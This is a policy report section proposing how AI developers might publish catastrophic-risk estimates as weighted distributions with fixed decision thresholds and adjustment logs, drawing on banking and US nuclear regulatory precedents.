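Suppose the evaluators learn six months after release that their most pessimistic estimate was right. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it, and the public will have faced about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. If the developer let people download the model, nobody can recall the copies, and the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade is nearly 10%.

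One response is to inflate the risk estimate to be safe. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, quoted by Siu and colleagues, warned against this in 1991. It wanted analysts to estimate risk realistically and regulators to add caution when they used the result. If both add caution, nobody knows how cautious the final decision is. Banks keep the estimate separate from the caution by holding capital as the safety margin instead of inflating their loan-loss provisions.

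AI developers should keep the risk estimate separate from the risk limit too. The estimate should be the evaluators' honest average, and the limit should be lower for releases that nobody can reverse. A regulator might allow a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe for a model that the developer can withdraw and 0.01% for one that people can download.

### Moving five points of weight

A developer can game a distribution as well as a label. In the biology example, moving five percentage points of weight from the worst view to the mildest would bring the mean below the 0.1% limit. Publishing only the current distribution wouldn't expose this, because readers would see weights of 65%, 30% and 5% without knowing that they had been 60%, 30% and 10% three months earlier.

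Suppose the company publishes both sets of weights and the result under each view.

| View of the model | Added annual risk, March | Added annual risk, June | Weight, March | Weight, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory skill is still the obstacle | 0.01% | 0.01% | 60% | 65% |
| Some attackers get further than before | 0.1% | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| The main obstacle is gone | 1% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
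| Mean | 0.136% | 0.0865% | | |

With *r* for the risk under a view and *w* for its weight, a reader can split the change in the mean into two parts:

$$\text{change} = \sum w_{\text{new}}(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}) + \sum (w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})\,r_{\text{old}}$$

The first sum is the change in risk under each view, and the second is the effect of revising how likely each view is to be right. Here the first sum is zero, and the second is the whole fall of 0.0495 percentage points. If the company had instead improved its safeguards enough to cut the risk by 40% under every view, the mean would have fallen to 0.0816%, and the whole change would appear in the first sum. A reader would then ask for evidence about the safeguards instead of the reason for changing the weights.

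The company may have changed the weights honestly. A laboratory trial could justify the new weights if its result was half as likely under the worst view as under the middle one, and slightly more likely under the mildest view than under the middle one. Readers can ask whether the company ran such a trial between March and June. If the launch date got closer in those months and nothing else happened, the change looks like the optimism of a bank short of capital.

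The company could also publish the weight on the worst view at which its decision changes. If the middle view stays at 30%, the mean rises above 0.1% once the worst view's weight passes about 6.4%. A reader who gives the worst view 8% and one who gives it 20% would both withhold the model, so they don't need to agree on the exact weight.

### A report with a distribution and a threshold

The reporting form below includes a published distribution and keeps a threshold that triggers action. It is original to this report, and no developer or regulator uses it.

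| Part of the report | Entry in the biology example |
|---|---|
| Named views, with the evidence for each | The three views in the previous table |
| Weights now and in the last report | 65%, 30%, 5% (previously 60%, 30%, 10%) |
| Added annual risk under each view | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% |
| Summary before other adjustments | Mean of 0.0865%; 5% chance that the risk is above 0.1% |
| Weight at which the decision changes | 6.4% on the worst view |
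| Risks left out | Attacks that combine this model with other companies' models |
| Decision rule, fixed before testing | Withhold the model if the adjusted mean is above 0.1% |

The report would also contain a log of every adjustment.

| Adjustment | Effect on the mean | Reason | Removal condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on the worst view | −0.0495 points | Novices gained little from the model in a laboratory trial | A repeat trial or a stronger model gives a different result |
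| Allowance for users whom the safety filters may miss | +0.02 points | The company has not checked its contractors' accounts | An audit confirms that the filters cover every account |

The second entry works like a bank's overlay. It raises the mean to 0.1065%, so the company has to withhold the model until the audit finishes. Managers can't remove the allowance just because they feel more confident or want to launch. If the audit finds that thousands of accounts had no filters for months, the company should correct its earlier reports and list the correction separately from changes of judgement.

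An outside reviewer can use the same form with different weights. A reviewer who preferred weights of 40%, 40% and 20% would get a mean of 0.244%, and readers could see how far apart the two sides were and which view they disagreed on.

Reviewers could see from the form if a company kept its weights the same but lowered the risk under the worst view from 1% to 0.6%, which would bring the March mean down to 0.096%. They could not see if the company had left out a view with a high risk estimate, so they need the right to add views as well as change weights.

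### Which number should trigger action

The rule could use the mean, an upper percentile or the exceedance probability. The last two can be the same test, because capping the 95th percentile at 0.1% means allowing at most a 5% chance that the risk is above 0.1%. But moving the five points of weight changes the two published figures by different amounts. The 95th percentile falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, while the exceedance probability only halves, from 10% to 5%.

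The table applies three rules to four versions of the example. A model passes the first rule if its mean risk is at most 0.1%, the second if the 95th percentile of its risk is at most 0.1%, and the third if the chance that its risk is above 0.1% is at most 5%.

| Version | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of being above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March weights | 0.136%, fails | 1%, fails | 10%, fails |
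| June weights | 0.0865%, passes | 0.1%, passes | 5%, passes |
| June weights, worst view at 50% a year | 2.54%, fails | 0.1%, passes | 5%, passes |
| June weights, middle view at 0.11% a year | 0.0895%, passes | 0.11%, fails | 35%, fails |

The change in weights affects the result under every rule. In the third version, a model that might cause a catastrophe every other year passes the percentile and exceedance rules because they don't measure how far above the limit the risk might be. In the fourth, a tiny increase in the middle view multiplies the exceedance probability by seven. Using more views would smooth out that jump but would not fix the failure in the third version.

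The mean is the best trigger of the three. Siu and colleagues report that NRC staff discussed using two tests for reactors, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, and chose the mean alone. The mean is a single figure that is easy to compare with a limit, and it reflects the whole distribution.

The exceedance probability is still useful for deciding how to release a model that passes. At the June weights, there is a 5% chance that the true risk is ten times the limit, which is a good reason to start with few users. A fuller rule, with invented limits, could have three outcomes:

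- If the mean is above 0.1%, the company withholds the model.
- If the mean is between 0.03% and 0.1%, or there is more than a 1% chance that the risk is above 0.1%, the company releases the model in stages, after an outside review.
- Otherwise, the company releases the model normally.

Moving five points of weight would then lead to an outside review instead of leaving the company free to proceed as it likes. Even if the evaluators dropped the worst view and gave its weight to the mildest, the mean would be 0.037%, still high enough to require the review.

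### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear regulators already use a similar method to compare uncertain estimates with limits. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), reactor operators compare the mean increase in core-damage frequency with the commission's guidelines.

The NRC's limits depend on a plant's total risk as well as the increase. The NRC considers a change that adds between one in a million and one in 100,000 to the annual risk only if the operator can reasonably show that the plant's total annual risk is below one in 10,000. AI developers need a limit on total risk too, because several of a company's models could each stay under a limit of 0.1% and together exceed it.

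The NRC can use discretion near the blurry lines between risk regions, but operators who approve their own changes cannot. If the estimate is above the guideline, they cannot treat it as met, although they may take the case to the NRC. AI developers approve their own releases, so their limit should be sharp unless an outside authority decides.

Reactor operators must test reasonable alternatives to their assumptions. An alternative counts as reasonable only if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. This keeps the number of alternatives manageable for reactors. The same criteria would be harder to apply to biological risk from AI, where few assumptions are broadly accepted.

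Even when the estimated risk is low, the NRC requires defence in depth (several layers of protection), partly to guard against failures that the calculation omits because nobody foresaw them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer shouldn't remove a layer of safeguards just because its mean risk estimate is low. Where uncertainty is high, the NRC expects operators to introduce changes slowly and monitor equipment closely enough to notice deterioration long before it endangers the public.

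The rules for burying nuclear waste are even closer to the proposed form. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* require a repository to have less than one chance in 10 of leaking more than a set amount over 10,000 years, and less than one in 1,000 of leaking ten times that amount. The second limit covers the kind of extreme risk that a single exceedance rule misses.

The applicant for a repository calculates many curves, each showing how probable leaks of different sizes are under one set of assumptions. A companion rule, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, requires the applicant to display the full range of these curves and to show with 95% confidence that their mean meets the limits. The applicant must also produce enough curves to have a 95% chance that the highest is beyond the 99th percentile. With random draws, that takes at least 299 curves,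 the smallest *n* for which:

$$1 - 0.99^n \geq 0.95$$

Readers can therefore see the spread, and the mean still gives a yes or a no.

The nuclear precedent has limits, because reactor analysts have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and the NRC can refuse an application. The NRC has also proposed its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, says removes "rigid frameworks". But nuclear regulators have shown that an agency can require a full account of uncertainty and still decide questions such as whether a plant may test a valve less often.

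### Misreading, lawsuits and attackers

Readers may take the top of a range for a forecast, or take a wide range as proof that nobody knows anything. The mean can also confuse them, and Siu and colleagues admit that it "has no everyday intuitive meaning". In their example, the mean frequency of core damage is 2.7 times the median and sits at the 76th percentile. They wrote their guide partly because critics complained after the 2011 Fukushima accident that risk assessments had failed to predict it. They reply that a risk assessment doesn't predict the next accident, just as the odds on two dice don't predict the next throw.

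A developer can reduce the confusion by stating the decision first and then describing the views in plain words. "There is a 5% chance that the model removes the main obstacle to an attack" is easier to understand than a percentile. Regulators can help by stating clearly what they expect. The waste rules, for example, do not demand "complete assurance", according to the copy on FindLaw. Some readers will still misunderstand, but readers misunderstand labels too, and a label provides no figure to correct them with.

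Companies' lawyers have a more serious objection: after a disaster, a plaintiff could quote a published risk of 0.0865% as proof that the company knew of the danger, or quote the adjustment log as proof that it rationalized the release. The form reduces the first problem by having the company promise only to withhold any model whose adjusted mean is above 0.1%. A company can keep that promise, but it can't guarantee that the true risk is below 0.1%.

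A log with dated reasons would also help an honest company show that it acted in good faith, which already matters under the Illinois law. It would rightly count against a company that changed its probability weights to meet a launch date. But a company that publishes numbers takes a legal risk that a rival avoids by only calling its risk "low". Voluntary reporting will therefore probably stay vague unless lawmakers require numbers from every company and protect those whose honest estimates turn out to be wrong.

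Publishing some details could help attackers, but publishing most of the form would not. A reader needs to know that, on one view, "the main obstacle is gone", but not what the obstacle is or how the model removes it. Anthropic already withholds passages that would increase the risk of misuse, shares them with some outside reviewers, and asks those reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a synopsis of the redactions in the public version, so readers have some idea of what was withheld.

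The adjustment log needs more care, because an entry stating that contractors' accounts may lack safety filters would show attackers which accounts to steal. The company should report such a gap to its reviewer or regulator at once, include its effect in the published mean, and describe it publicly only after closing it. Until then, the company could publish the size of the adjustment in the log and list the reason as "a safeguard under repair".
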